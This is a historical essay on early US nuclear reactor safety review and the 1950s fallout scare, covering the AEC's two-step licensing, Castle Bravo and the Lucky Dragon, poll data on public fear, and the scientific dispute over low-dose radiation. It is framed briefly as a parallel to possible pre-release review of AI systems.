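# Fear of Fallout and Early Reactor Safety Review

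## Radiation dose, nuclear reactors and the Atomic Energy Commission

In the 1950s the United States began to license nuclear power reactors. A company that wanted to build one first had to satisfy a federal agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), about the plant's safety. No commercial reactor had yet had an accident, and none existed at the start of the decade. Over the same years the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain tested nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. The tests produced fallout, radioactive particles that fell near the test site within hours or across the world over years. Fallout turned radiation from a concern of doctors and physicists into a public fear. Historical evidence is needed to judge how much the review of reactors was due to that fear and how much to cautious experts, insurance or party politics. A similar question now is whether public worry about artificial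 intelligence will lead governments to examine AI systems before their release.

### Radiation and dose

Radiation is energy that travels as rays or particles. X rays come mostly from machines. Gamma rays, alpha particles and beta particles come from radioactive atoms, whose unstable nuclei break down spontaneously. Mazuzan and Walker (1984) explain in *Controlling the Atom* that radiation passing through matter collides with atoms and often strips electrons from them, leaving charged fragments called ions. This is why it is called ionising radiation. In living tissue these changes can kill a cell or cause it to mutate.

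The harm from radiation depends on the dose, how fast the body receives it, which organs it reaches and the kind of radiation. X rays and gamma rays penetrate deep into the body from outside. Alpha and beta particles do not, but they do serious damage if a person breathes in or swallows the material that emits them. In the 1920s, workers who painted watch dials with radium often licked their brushes to a point. The radium settled in their bones, where no treatment could remove it, and some of them died. Fallout and reactor accidents can both cause this kind of internal exposure by putting radioactive material into air, water and food.

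Two older radiation units appear throughout the history. The roentgen (r) measures X rays or gamma rays by the ionisation they produce under prescribed conditions. The rem, which specialists came to prefer in the 1950s, measures the biological effect of a dose. For X rays and gamma rays, 1 r counts as 1 rem. At the end of the 1950s, the recommended limit for an American radiation worker was an average of 5 rem a year, a third of the limit at the start of the decade.

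Acute exposure, a heavy dose over a short time, causes visible injuries such as burns and hair loss, and it can kill. Two accidents in the wartime and post-war bomb programme, in August 1945 and May 1946, each killed a researcher in this way. Low-level exposure, in small amounts often spread over years, produces no symptoms at the time. Any harm comes later, as a raised chance of cancer or as mutations passed on to descendants, and it is hard to distinguish from illness that would have occurred anyway. Scientists in the 1950s agreed about the acute effects but disagreed about whether there was a threshold dose below which radiation does no harm to the exposed person. Most people who worried about fallout were worried about low doses, and Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, observe that the controversy showed the public how little scientists knew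 about them.

### What a bomb and a reactor have in common

Nuclear bombs and reactors both rely on fission. When a neutron strikes the nucleus of a uranium-235 atom, the nucleus splits and releases heat and more neutrons, which split further atoms in a chain reaction. In both warheads and power stations, each split leaves a pair of lighter nuclei, called fission products, most of which are radioactive. Many are isotopes (variants of an element with different numbers of neutrons) that do not occur in nature. Most decay fairly quickly, but some last for decades. One of these, strontium-90, behaves chemically like calcium and collects in bone.

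A reactor produces fission products gradually and holds them inside its fuel, where they build up as the plant runs, whereas a bomb produces them in an instant and scatters them.

A reactor cannot explode like a bomb, mainly because a nuclear blast requires uranium to come together extremely fast. According to How Everything Works' *Nuclear Reactors*, a physics text, bomb designers had to bring together more than enough uranium for a chain reaction in much less than a millionth of a second. Uranium that comes together slowly gets very hot and may burst, but it does not produce a nuclear blast. Reactor fuel also contains a much smaller share of uranium-235. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* gives 3.5 to 5 percent for a typical modern reactor and 90 percent or more for weapons-grade uranium. A reactor holds around 60 tons of uranium, of which only about three are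 uranium-235, according to *What Is a Chain Reaction* by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over the AEC's safety work in the 1970s. Control rods, which absorb neutrons, limit the reaction further.

Dilute fuel cannot be the whole explanation, since some early designs did not use it. The most disputed reactor of the 1950s, a "fast breeder" planned for the Michigan shore of Lake Erie, had an inner core of fissionable uranium-235. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union* (1961), Justice Brennan wrote that the building over it could contain an explosion equal to 1,000 pounds of TNT, more than any expert witness thought an accident was at all likely to cause. The bombs of 1945 each released the equivalent of more than 10,000 tons of TNT.

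The main danger in a reactor is the escape of fission products. If the cooling fails, or the reaction produces heat faster than the cooling can remove it, the fuel can overheat, melt and release them. If the building also fails, the wind can carry radioactive material to people who live nearby. The physicist Edward Teller, who chaired the AEC's first reactor safety committee, wrote that an error in making a car might kill up to ten people and an error in an airplane 150, but a release from a reactor in the wrong place could endanger a whole city.

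In 1957 the AEC's staff estimated the injuries and property damage from the worst possible accidents at a typical reactor, which they assumed would produce 500 megawatts of heat. In the resulting report, *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants*, they judged a catastrophe extremely unlikely, based on theory and a short record with government reactors. C. Rogers McCullough, who chaired the AEC's outside safety advisers, had told Congress in 1956 that deciding whether a hazard was acceptably low was "a matter of competent judgment".

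Nuclear power stations held the same radioactive substances as fallout, so people in the 1950s could reasonably wonder how likely these were to escape. They were mistaken if they expected a power station to explode like the Hiroshima bomb.

### The AEC's three functions

Congress created the AEC in 1946 as a civilian body of five commissioners with a government monopoly over nuclear materials and reactors. Its main work was making weapons. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened the field to private companies, chiefly for Cold War prestige. The agency continued to build and test weapons, but now it also had to promote commercial nuclear power and regulate the safety of the commercial plants.

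The government meant to promote atomic energy from the start. On signing the law, Eisenhower (1954), in *Statement by the President*, looked forward to relieving taxpayers of the commercial costs of atomic energy while protecting the public interest. For the first generation of power reactors, Congress told the AEC to impose only "the minimum amount" of regulation consistent with its duties to national security and public health. Willard Libby, a chemist and AEC commissioner, warned his colleagues in 1955 that the new technology might be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation". The Division of Civilian Application, which processed licence applications, was also responsible for encouraging civilian uses.

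Members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, the congressional body that oversaw the AEC, had considered setting up two agencies, one to develop the technology and one to regulate it. According to Mazuzan and Walker, they kept a single agency for practical reasons. Trained people were scarce, and two agencies would have competed for them. The technology was also so new that separate agencies might have worked at cross-purposes.

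Walker and Wellock conclude that the three functions proved incompatible in a single agency, and that the priority the AEC gave to weapons and promotion gradually damaged its credibility on safety. They wrote as historians on the NRC's staff, so they had no obvious motive to be hard on its predecessor, and the conclusion seems well founded. The AEC assured Americans that test fallout posed little risk and would later vouch for the power plants, so anyone who stopped believing it about fallout had a reason to doubt it about reactors too.

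### The two-step licence

A company that wanted to operate a reactor needed the AEC's approval twice, first to build the plant and then to run it.

To get a construction permit, a company submitted a hazards report covering the proposed site, design, plan of operation and safety features. The AEC's staff and the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), a panel of part-time outside experts, examined the report before the commissioners made a decision. The AEC judged each application individually because there were too many untried designs for it to write universal engineering standards. The information submitted had to give "reasonable assurance" that a plant of the general type proposed could operate at that site "without undue risk to the health and safety of the public". The design did not have to be final, and a company could leave out technical information if it explained why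 and said when it would supply the rest.

When construction was complete, the company applied for an operating licence, which would allow it to load fuel and start the reactor. To grant the licence, the AEC had to find that the plant's actual design would adequately protect the public.

In January 1956 the Power Reactor Development Company, a consortium led by Detroit Edison, applied to build a reactor on Lake Erie, about 35 miles from the center of Detroit and 30 miles from the center of Toledo. The ACRS reported that there was not enough information to give assurance that the reactor could run there without public hazard. In August the commissioners voted three to one to grant a construction permit anyway, on condition that the company settle the open questions before it operated the plant. The law did not then require a public hearing, and they held none. Commissioner Harold Vance admitted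 that they would not ordinarily issue a permit on such terms, but said that waiting might delay "a very important program".

Three labour unions challenged the permit. In 1960 a federal appeals court ruled for them, on the ground that the AEC had to make the same safety finding before construction as before operation. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling in June 1961. It held that the AEC had to make some finding about safety before construction, but could put off the definitive one until the company asked to operate the plant. The Court declined to assume that the AEC would give way, despite the objection that an agency will find it hard to refuse a licence to a finished plant that has cost its owners millions. The AEC said that the company had known its permit was provisional since "before the first shovel of dirt was moved".

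Two-step licensing has lasted. The NRC's *Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process* states that every plant then operating had gone through both steps, and that the agency added a single combined licence as an alternative in 1989.

### Anticipatory review

Anticipatory review is an official examination of a technology's safety that takes place before anyone builds or releases it and is not prompted by an accident with that technology. The term excludes companies testing their own products and governments investigating after a disaster. Other sources of the same hazard may already have caused harm. By the 1950s radiation had injured X-ray operators and killed dial painters, so reviewers had a fair idea of what escaped fission products could do to a body, but they had no record of accidents at commercial power plants.

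Teller, quoted by Mazuzan and Walker, gives the clearest account of his committee's early method. Because real errors could be catastrophic, "the trials had to be on paper". The committee asked a reactor's designers to imagine the worst possible accident and to design equipment that would prevent it. Its members then tried to think of something worse. If they found a plausible mishap that the designers had missed, they rejected the analysis as inadequate. The committee's first engineer told Teller that safeguards should be based on experience, not theory. He resigned after one meeting, though he cited the pressure of other work.

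At that stage the government owned every reactor and the committee only gave advice. The 1954 Act extended review to private companies and tied it to a licence. The Lake Erie permit shows that a review could be anticipatory without being severe, and the strictness of review is a separate question from why it existed.

### Three claims about public fear

The claim that fear of fallout lay behind reactor safety review can mean that fear created the review, sustained support for it once it existed, or made it stricter. People often confuse these claims, but any one of them could be true while the others are false.

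The evidence on whether public fear led to reactor safety review consists mostly of dates and stated reasons. The claim is stronger if review began after the public became alarmed, and if the people who set it up mentioned that alarm in their minutes, reports or testimony. Americans had been uneasy about the atomic bomb since 1945, but Mazuzan and Walker date sustained public interest in radiation hazards to the mid-1950s. A safety committee created before then could not have been a response to the fallout controversy, though it might have been partly a response to the older fear of the bomb.

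It is harder to establish whether fear sustained review, because that depends on what would have happened without the fear. The most useful evidence comes from cases, such as the 1956 permit, in which somebody with power wanted to hurry or weaken the review. One can then look at who resisted, what they said, and whether they were answering to voters. Other explanations have to be tested on the same cases. Supporters of nuclear power knew that one bad accident could ruin the industry, so they had their own reason to want review. Reactor owners and insurers worried about liability, and Democrats on the Joint Committee had a running quarrel with the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss.

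Opinion polls are relevant to this claim only if they show that people connected fallout with power plants. Someone who feared bomb tests but liked the idea of nuclear electricity would have wanted a test ban and might have had no view on reactor licensing.

To judge whether fear made review stricter, one has to compare permitted doses, distance from cities, containment buildings and public hearings before and after the alarm grew. These requirements do not necessarily change together. A lower permitted dose restricts what a plant may release in normal operation, but it does not determine how strong the building must be to survive an accident. A stricter rule can also have little practical effect. When international experts cut their recommended dose limit for workers in 1956, Libby reassured Strauss that the AEC already operated within the new one.

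Timing is weak evidence of whether science or public fear led to a stricter rule, because scientists were revising their views of radiation in the same years that the public became alarmed. Public alarm could also influence scientific advice. It could prompt officials to commission a study, and experts who sat on committees also read newspapers. A stricter rule with a scientific justification may therefore be partly a response to public fear. The best evidence would be a record of what the people who wrote the rule thought they were responding to.

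## Castle Bravo, the Lucky Dragon and the spread of public alarm

Public alarm about fallout began in the spring of 1954, after an American hydrogen bomb injured people eighty miles or more from the explosion. Fallout from a Nevada test had reached towns in Utah in 1953, but the public reacted fairly calmly. Comparing the two cases suggests some of what turns a radiation hazard into a public fear.

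### The Nevada test of May 1953

On 19 May 1953 the AEC exploded an atomic bomb at its Nevada Proving Grounds, and the wind carried radioactive particles more than a hundred miles from the site. The agency advised people in St. George, Utah, to stay indoors until the cloud had passed. It also stopped traffic on main highways in southern Utah and northern Nevada to check for contamination. Officials said the radiation was too weak to harm anyone.

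Sheep farmers in southern Utah then complained of extraordinarily heavy losses in their herds at the time of the tests. The AEC investigated and announced in January 1954 that it could not attribute the deaths to radiation. Mazuzan and Walker note that the announcement omitted the doubts of some of the scientists who worked on the inquiry. The New York Times commented that the report "was not much consolation to the sheepmen" but implied reassurance for everyone else.

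Mazuzan and Walker call the public reaction generally restrained. They do not explain why, but it probably helped that the known losses were animals and that the agency that had exploded the bomb also ran the investigation, which left newspapers without an equally authoritative rival account. Neither was true of the Pacific test the following March.

### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, under the code name Castle Bravo. The bomb had a yield of 15 megatons, meaning that it released as much energy as 15 million tons of TNT. That was about a thousand times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, and roughly two and a half times what the designers had expected. (They had predicted 5 or 6 megatons.)

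The designers underestimated Bravo's yield because they misjudged its fuel. A hydrogen bomb uses a fission explosion to compress and heat a second stage, in which light nuclei fuse together. Bravo's second stage contained lithium deuteride, a solid compound of lithium and deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. When a neutron strikes the isotope lithium-6, the nucleus breaks up and leaves tritium, a still heavier form of hydrogen that fuses readily with deuterium. Lithium-6 made up at most 40 percent of the lithium in the bomb, and nearly all the rest was lithium-7. The designers assumed that lithium-7 would not contribute, but the very fast neutrons from the fusion reactions broke it up too, producing more tritium. The bomb therefore had much more usable fuel than they had expected. The extra fusion released more neutrons, which split more of the uranium packed around the fuel. This increased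 both the yield and the amount of fission products, the main source of dangerous fallout.

Bravo exploded close to the ground. The fireball pulverised coral from the reef and drew it into the cloud, where it mixed with fission products and fell back to the surface. According to Mazuzan and Walker, the heavy fallout covered a cigar-shaped area about 220 miles long and up to 40 miles wide. That is roughly 7,000 square miles, larger than Connecticut. The bombs of 1945 had killed by blast, heat and radiation within a limited area around the explosion, but Bravo's fallout could give a dangerous dose to people far outside the range of the blast.

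Bravo also added to the slower, worldwide fallout, a problem the AEC already knew about. In a 1953 study of the consequences of nuclear war, the agency had concluded that strontium-90 was probably the most important isotope for long-range effects.

The wind carried the heavy fallout over inhabited atolls, chiefly Rongelap and Utirik. According to *Better Dead than Red, or Not?* (Fazzi, 2024), the test forced the evacuation of 236 Marshallese and the withdrawal of the staff supervising it. The islanders waited about three days for evacuation, and many suffered radiation sickness. But a Japanese fishing boat drew most of the world's attention.

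The Lucky Dragon was fishing for tuna eighty to ninety miles from Bikini when the Castle Bravo bomb went off. Radioactive ash fell on its 23 crew members, who developed burns, nausea and hair loss. About six months later the chief radioman, Kuboyama Aikichi, died.

Historians disagree about what killed him. Fazzi attributes the death to complications of radiation sickness. Mazuzan and Walker allow that radiation may have killed him directly, but they think he more likely died of hepatitis from a blood transfusion given to treat the radiation sickness. The disagreement matters for estimating how large a dose of fallout is fatal, but it matters less for the history of public opinion, since in both accounts the American bomb test led to his death.

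In Japan the alarm spread to food. The crew had brought their tuna home, and some of it was sold before anyone realised it was radioactive. Inspectors later found contaminated fish on other boats, and many people stopped buying tuna. Mazuzan and Walker describe the Japanese reaction to the news as a panic. It seems understandable, since shoppers could not see or taste the contamination and had to rely on officials to tell them which fish was safe. American parents would later face much the same problem with milk.

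### What the AEC told the public

The AEC at first described the Bravo test as "routine". It soon became obvious that the bomb was much larger than any before it and had spread dangerous radioactivity far beyond the test site, but the agency did not publish a full account of fallout for almost a year. By November 1954 Time magazine was reporting that "talk and worry" about fallout was spreading. Strauss, the AEC's chairman, said at a news conference on 17 December that his staff was studying the subject and he hoped to release information later.

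Ralph Lapp, a physicist who wrote about atomic energy for general readers, calculated the pattern of Bravo's fallout using data from a speech by Commissioner Libby and from Japanese scientists. Mazuzan and Walker judge his result accurate. He published it before the AEC published its own, and critics then attacked the agency for withholding information. If the AEC delayed to keep the facts from the Soviet Union, it is hard to see what the delay achieved, because Soviet physicists could presumably have done the same calculation.

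The AEC released its report on 15 February 1955. Strauss had wanted to publish it as soon as it was complete, partly to counter press coverage he thought sensational, but other officials objected, especially Secretary of State John Foster Dulles. The agency was therefore less secretive than it appeared to the public.

*Statement by Lewis L. Strauss*, the introduction to the report, presented "fallout" as the word "now" used for what follows a nuclear explosion. The term was evidently still new enough to need introducing almost a year after Bravo.

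The report was meant both to prepare Americans for a nuclear attack and to defend nuclear testing, and these purposes conflicted. It described the hydrogen bomb's power and the huge area that fallout could cover, and it recommended "simple precautionary measures". In defense of testing, the AEC maintained that fallout from tests had not exposed Americans to significant radiation, and that the small risk was worth taking for national security. Mazuzan and Walker consider the report straightforward and dispassionate, but they think its contents were bound to disturb people. Readers who learned that one bomb could contaminate thousands of square miles might well not have been reassured by what the AEC said about tests in Nevada.

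The United States exploded small atomic bombs in Nevada early in 1955, and the Soviet Union tested hydrogen bombs later that year. These tests raised radioactivity over large areas and revived public anxiety. Strauss, confident that the AEC's position was sound, asked the National Academy of Sciences for an independent study of radiation. The Academy's report of June 1956 found that fallout to date was a minor hazard but stressed the genetic risk of any exposure. The Washington Post wrote that the report was impossible to read without "profound apprehension".

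Some of the anxiety had effects that nobody at the AEC had intended. Doctors complained that patients were refusing X-rays they needed. The cover of McCall's, a women's magazine, carried the line "Radioactivity Is Poisoning Your Children" for an article by the film-maker Pare Lorentz, who wanted all countries to stop testing. Libby privately called the article a "terrible thing" and wrote to the editor that natural background radiation was far greater than anything from atomic energy. The AEC also denied a rumour that Strauss would not eat seafood until somebody had checked it with a Geiger counter.

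### The campaign against testing

Prime Minister Nehru of India made the first prominent call for a halt to testing on 2 April 1954, a month after Bravo, and the Eisenhower administration briefly considered a moratorium. *The Politics of Failure* (Graham, 1989), a study of more than 500 opinion surveys on nuclear weapons and arms control, lists other responses in the year after Bravo. The Pope warned about fallout at Easter, the White House received many letters asking for an end to testing, and Eisenhower appointed Harold Stassen as a special assistant for disarmament, partly to calm the controversy.

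In the 1956 presidential election, the Democratic candidate, Adlai Stevenson, proposed a test ban and questioned what the administration had said about fallout. Mazuzan and Walker find no sign that he reduced public confidence in Eisenhower, and in a Minnesota poll that October only 17 percent called the test-ban proposal a major election issue. Graham finds that the campaign split opinion on testing sharply along party lines during the election and for about six months afterwards. This had not happened before and did not happen again before the treaty of 1963. Poll answers from those months may have reflected which candidate people liked as much as what they thought about fallout.

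The issue returned in the spring of 1957, when the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were all testing. Albert Schweitzer, the philosopher and humanitarian, publicly expressed alarm about fallout, and Libby replied that it posed no appreciable risk. The Nobel Prize-winning chemist Linus Pauling started a petition for an international agreement to end tests, and nearly two thousand American scientists signed it. So many letters reached the White House that Strauss told Eisenhower the pressure had the "earmarks of organization", and the president repeated the suspicion at a press conference.

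The National Committee for a SANE Nuclear Policy, founded in 1957, grew to 150 chapters, according to Arms Control Wonk's *The First Debate Over Downwinders*. The American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker organisation, supported it, and Women Strike for Peace joined the campaign in 1961.

On 20 February 1958 Pauling debated Edward Teller, by then the best-known scientific advocate of testing, on KQED, a public television station in San Francisco. Teller said that nobody had proved fallout was dangerous, and that any danger was small compared with that of a nuclear war, which testing helped to deter. Elsewhere he had compared the risk of worldwide fallout to that of being an ounce overweight. Pauling argued that even low levels of radiation damaged public health. Teller conceded that testing might cause some genetic damage, but said that evolution would be impossible without some change.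 Arms Control Wonk argues that Teller's strategic argument won, although Pauling was right about health.

Both men could have agreed on the number of deaths and still disagreed about testing. A television discussion from the same period, in the archive of the Boston public broadcaster WGBH, shows this more clearly than the debate. Earl Ubell, the science editor of the New York Herald Tribune, said that the country accepted perhaps a hundred accidental deaths a year in order to keep a standing army, and that its leaders were making a similar choice about fallout. Stanley Livingston, a physicist, replied that fallout also came down on people in other countries, and that no single nation normally has the right to expose them to it. Ubell's comparison also leaves out that many soldiers choose to enlist, while nobody chose to be exposed to fallout.

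In the United States, public worry came to focus on milk. Strontium-90 fell on pasture, cows ate the grass, and children drank the milk. In the late 1950s a federal health agency measured radioactivity in milk from ten areas and found the highest level in St. Louis. One local headline read "How radioactive is St. Louis milk?" The Post-Dispatch reported that strontium-90 in sufficient quantity could cause bone cancer and leukaemia, that the amounts in milk were much lower, and that nobody had determined how much was dangerous.

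St. Louis was also the home of the Committee for Nuclear Information, a group of scientists and other citizens driven mainly by the cell biologist Barry Commoner. It distributed information about strontium-90, and from the end of 1958 it ran the Baby Tooth Survey. Growing teeth take up strontium-90 along with calcium, so the committee asked parents to send in their children's shed baby teeth and had the strontium measured. A shed tooth records what a child absorbed while the tooth was forming. Getting that record from bone would have required surgery or an autopsy. The survey also involved families in measuring the hazard. Fazzi writes that reports of contaminated milk led to nationwide surveys, which helped make testing a public health question.

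The United States and the Soviet Union stopped testing from November 1958 until September 1961. Fazzi credits public pressure, which probably contributed, since Dulles was worried about the damage tests were doing to opinion, but it was not the only cause. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered a moratorium five weeks after the Teller–Pauling debate, just after a long series of Soviet tests and just before an American one. Arms Control Wonk reports that Eisenhower's scientific advisers urged him to accept, but that he first sided with the Pentagon and the AEC. The United States carried out 77 tests in 1958.

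When the Soviet Union resumed testing, it announced explosions of up to 50 megatons, and the scientists repeated their argument with larger numbers. Time's *The Atom* gives Pauling's estimate that one 50-megaton bomb would cause 40,000 babies to be born with physical defects over the next few generations. Teller called the danger "grossly and improperly exaggerated". The US Public Health Service said fallout levels in America did not "warrant undue public concern".

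On 5 August 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in outer space. They could still test underground, and in Arms Control Wonk's view Khrushchev agreed only after his scientists had shown that they could improve weapons that way. The treaty thus prevented most further fallout but did little to limit the arms race. France and China did not sign, and China tested in the atmosphere until 1980.

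### What the polls measured

Pollsters asked Americans about fallout and testing throughout these years. The table gives some of the results where both the question and the figures survive.

| Date | Sample | Question or subject | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 1954 | National | Go ahead with hydrogen bomb tests | 71% in favour | Graham |
| March or April 1955 | National | What is meant by fallout from a hydrogen bomb | 17% knew | Mazuzan and Walker; Graham |
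| May 1957 | National | Whether fallout is a "real danger" | 52% yes, 28% no, 20% did not know | Mazuzan and Walker |
| March 1960 | Minnesota | "A good idea or a poor idea" for the US to start nuclear tests again this year | 28% good, 51% poor, 18% no opinion | Graham |
| November 1961 | National | Knowledge of fallout | 56% knew | Graham |
| November 1961 | National | Whether fears about nuclear war or fallout had affected "your outlook on life or your plans for the future" | 15% yes | Graham |
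| November 1961 | Iowa | Whether the US should resume tests in the atmosphere | 55% should, 32% should not | Graham |
| August 1963 | National, the 77% who had heard of the test-ban treaty | Whether the Senate should approve it | 63% yes, 17% no, 20% no opinion | Graham |

Few people understood fallout at first. The poll in which 17 percent could explain the word took place only a month or two after the AEC's report. Mazuzan and Walker date the poll to April 1955, and Graham dates it to March. The rise to 56 percent by 1961 is the largest gain in public knowledge that Graham found on any nuclear or arms control subject. In the WGBH discussion, Ubell cited two surveys in which at least a third of Americans had never heard of fallout and about 12 percent understood it in even a basic technical sense. These results are compatible with Graham's if his pollsters accepted looser answers. Some of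 the 52 percent who called fallout a real danger in 1957 probably could not have said what it was.

That 52 percent is the best single piece of evidence that the fear was widespread, but it is a bare majority, and the question was crude. Respondents did not have to say whether they themselves were in danger, or how fallout compared with other risks. Someone thinking of fallout from a future war could say yes as easily as someone worried about fallout in milk.

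Most Americans still supported testing. Across all the surveys that Graham collected from 1946 to 1963, an average of 60 percent wanted tests to continue and 28 percent did not. In 1955 and early 1956, when the question did not mention that some people wanted tests to stop, support was between 80 and 84 percent. The only poll in which a majority opposed American tests was the Minnesota poll of March 1960, taken during the moratorium, when the United States would have been the first to break the truce if it had resumed testing. By 1961 a majority supported tests again, even before the Soviet Union resumed its own.

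Earlier scholars, among them the political scientist Eugene Rosi, concluded from such figures that opinion on testing was volatile. Graham argues instead that they mixed two questions that the public kept apart: whether the United States should go on testing while the Soviet Union could do so, and whether the two countries should agree to stop together. Americans mostly said yes to both, and their answers to each were fairly steady. This seems right to me as a reading of the wording, and it explains how a person could think fallout dangerous and still want the tests to go on. Mazuzan and Walker reach a similar view on different grounds, finding that the public worried more about falling behind the Soviet Union than about fallout.

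The Iowa poll gives an estimate of how many people opposed tests because of fallout. Of the 32 percent who were against resuming atmospheric tests, 36 percent mentioned the danger of testing as a reason, or about 12 percent of the whole sample. Others said that testing was unnecessary, or that other countries might stop if America did. One state in one month is thin evidence, but the figure is well below the share of people who thought fallout dangerous.

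Worry about fallout was not concentrated among the educated or well informed. Graham finds that, until Eisenhower began to move towards a test ban in 1957, people who followed foreign affairs closely supported testing more strongly than the general public did and were particularly unreceptive to the idea that fallout was a major problem. They came to support a test ban after the government did.

Poll results on public concern about nuclear testing depended on how pollsters asked. When interviewers named the subject, an average of 34 percent expressed strong interest in testing and related issues, and 60 percent did so for a question about fallout in April 1957. When interviewers asked people to name the country's most important problem or the main election issue, between 1 and 5 percent mentioned nuclear testing. Graham concludes that the public was only moderately interested in testing,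 less than in the risk of war, personal health or the economy, but more than in most diplomatic subjects. This is hard to reconcile with the "full-blown fallout scare" that, according to *From Activism to Apathy*, pervaded the nation. Part of the difference may be that national surveys could easily miss a few weeks of anxiety in a city where milk was in the news.

The polls provide the least evidence about what people did. In November 1961, soon after the Soviet Union had resumed testing and Kennedy had urged Americans to build fallout shelters, only 15 percent said their fears had affected their outlook or plans. Some of them were building or considering a shelter, some thought of moving, and a few were reluctant to have children. The question covered nuclear war as well as fallout, so the share who had changed their lives because of fallout alone must have been smaller. No question in the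 table covered whether people had written to the president, joined a group or changed what they fed their children.

Some patients refused X-rays, parents mailed teeth to St. Louis, and thousands of people wrote letters or joined SANE, but they were a small minority. For most Americans the worry was what this history will call diffuse concern, which is common in the population but not attached to a particular facility or law. Diffuse concern can still matter to politicians, who may expect it to turn into votes. Graham's rule of thumb is that a popular president can defy a majority of 50 to 59 percent on a foreign policy question, though doing so gives his opponents something to use against him, and that defying a larger majority is much harder. His scale measures support for policies, not beliefs about danger, so the 52 percent of 1957 does not fit it exactly. But Eisenhower did go on testing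 for more than a year after that poll.

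## The scientific dispute over low doses of radiation

Scientists disagreed about the effects of very small doses of radiation, such as the thousandth of a roentgen or so that the average American received from fallout each year. Geneticists had good evidence that even these doses did some harm to later generations. No one could tell from the data of the time whether they also caused cancer or leukaemia in the people exposed.

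### Mutations and thresholds

In 1927 the American geneticist Hermann Muller discovered that X-rays cause mutations in fruit flies in proportion to the dose. Other researchers later found the same straight-line relation at doses as low as 25 r. In June 1954 Alfred Sturtevant, a geneticist at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), discussed the implications for humans at a scientific meeting. According to *Edward Lewis and Radioactive Fallout* (Caron 2003), a thesis that draws on interviews with Caltech scientists, he concluded that radiation causes mutations in proportion to the dose, almost certainly without a threshold, that successive doses add up because mutated genes do not recover, and that the great majority of mutations harm the descendants who inherit them.

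If Sturtevant was right, 0.001 roentgen (r) a year for thirty years did as much genetic damage as 0.03 r in a single day. Nobody could confirm this in people. A survey of children born to survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had found no statistically significant rise in mutations, but even the AEC accepted that the result did not rule out an effect.

Sturtevant objected to an official statement in which Strauss had put the radiation from testing "far below the levels which could be harmful in any way to human beings". A geneticist could accept that the harm was small, but not that there was none. Sturtevant was not campaigning against the tests, and he allowed that the gains might be "worth the calculated risk". Muller, who had won a Nobel Prize for discovering that X-rays cause mutations, held similar views. In 1955 the AEC kept him out of the American delegation to an international conference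 on the peaceful uses of atomic energy because, it said, his paper mentioned the bombing of Hiroshima. He attended anyway, and the audience at the genetics session gave him a standing ovation.

Cancer was a harder problem. Most poisons have a threshold, because the body can dispose of a small amount. Pauling gave the example of sleeping pills, which do little harm at one a night but can kill if someone takes a month's supply at once. The AEC's doctors expected radiation to have a threshold too in the body's ordinary cells. But Muller had suggested in 1937 that the cancers that follow irradiation begin as mutations in those cells. If so, every dose that causes mutations should cause some cancers, in proportion to its size.

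A threshold would not by itself have made fallout harmless. Everyone already received radiation from rocks and cosmic rays, most Americans also had X-rays, and fallout added to the total. Pauling pointed out that a low threshold would make little difference, because fallout would push many people over it. George Beadle, who headed Caltech's biology division, said there was little to worry about if the threshold lay above the total from all sources.

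### Strontium-90

The strontium-90 in fallout made the question urgent because it gives its dose slowly, from inside the body. A hydrogen bomb throws much of it into the stratosphere. In 1956, scientists at the National Academy of Sciences estimated that it stayed there for ten years on average, give or take five. The AEC thought five years more likely. The strontium then falls on soil and leaves, largely in rain.

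Strontium-90 from fallout follows calcium through grass and milk into bone, and children deposit more of it than adults because their skeletons are growing. Its half-life is about 29 years, so bone that takes it up in childhood can receive radiation for decades. Its beta particles travel only a short way, so they irradiate the bone and the marrow inside it, where blood cells form. This is why scientists worried about bone cancer and leukaemia in particular.

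Researchers measured the contamination in micromicrocuries (millionths of a millionth of a curie, the standard unit of radioactivity) of strontium-90 per gram of calcium. They called one micromicrocurie per gram a "sunshine unit", after Project Sunshine, the AEC's study of the isotope. A congressional subcommittee later renamed it the strontium unit because the original name seemed intended to mislead. Officials treated 100 units as safe for the public. Wright Langham, a scientist at an AEC laboratory, told Congress that this level came from experience with people who had absorbed radium, so it was inferred from a different radioactive metal.

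### From one risk to two conclusions

The same fallout measurements can lead to very different estimates of deaths under the two views. To use invented numbers, if fallout gave each of 160 million Americans a 1 in 100,000 chance of a fatal cancer under the linear view, the expected toll would be 1,600 deaths. If a threshold existed and everyone's dose were below it, there would be no deaths.

People who accepted the linear view could still describe the result in different ways. An official could honestly call a chance of 1 in 100,000 negligible, since most people would ignore it, while a critic could just as honestly speak of 1,600 victims.

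In his book *No More War!* (1958), Pauling calculated that continued testing at the current rate would eventually cause 8,000 deaths from leukaemia a year worldwide. In a population of about 2.8 billion, that is a yearly risk of roughly 1 in 350,000 per person. Libby, who spoke for the AEC on fallout, preferred to emphasise the individual risk. In his open letter to Albert Schweitzer in April 1957, he called it "extremely small compared with other risks" that people normally accept. He observed that some brick houses exposed their occupants to many times more radiation than fallout did.

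Apart from the threshold issue, Pauling's total was weak because he multiplied by the world's population, although winds kept most of the fallout in the northern hemisphere. Edward Lewis, the Caltech geneticist whose risk estimate Pauling used, thought the total was exaggerated.

### The American and British reports of June 1956

The National Academy of Sciences study published on 12 June 1956 was the first official attempt to settle the argument. Mazuzan and Walker write that Strauss requested it. In an analysis for Harold Stassen, Eisenhower's disarmament assistant, Atomic Energy Commission (1956) staff attributed the study largely to nationwide concern after the Bravo test and to resolutions passed by scientific societies. Both accounts can be true, since public worry gave Strauss his reason to request the study.

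The Rockefeller Foundation funded the study, and more than a hundred scientists sat on its six committees, which covered genetics, pathology, agriculture and food, meteorology, oceanography and fisheries, and radioactive waste. The study did not depend on AEC money, but Shields Warren, who chaired the pathology committee, had directed the agency's Division of Biology and Medicine until 1952. Warren Weaver, a vice president of the Rockefeller Foundation, chaired the genetics committee.

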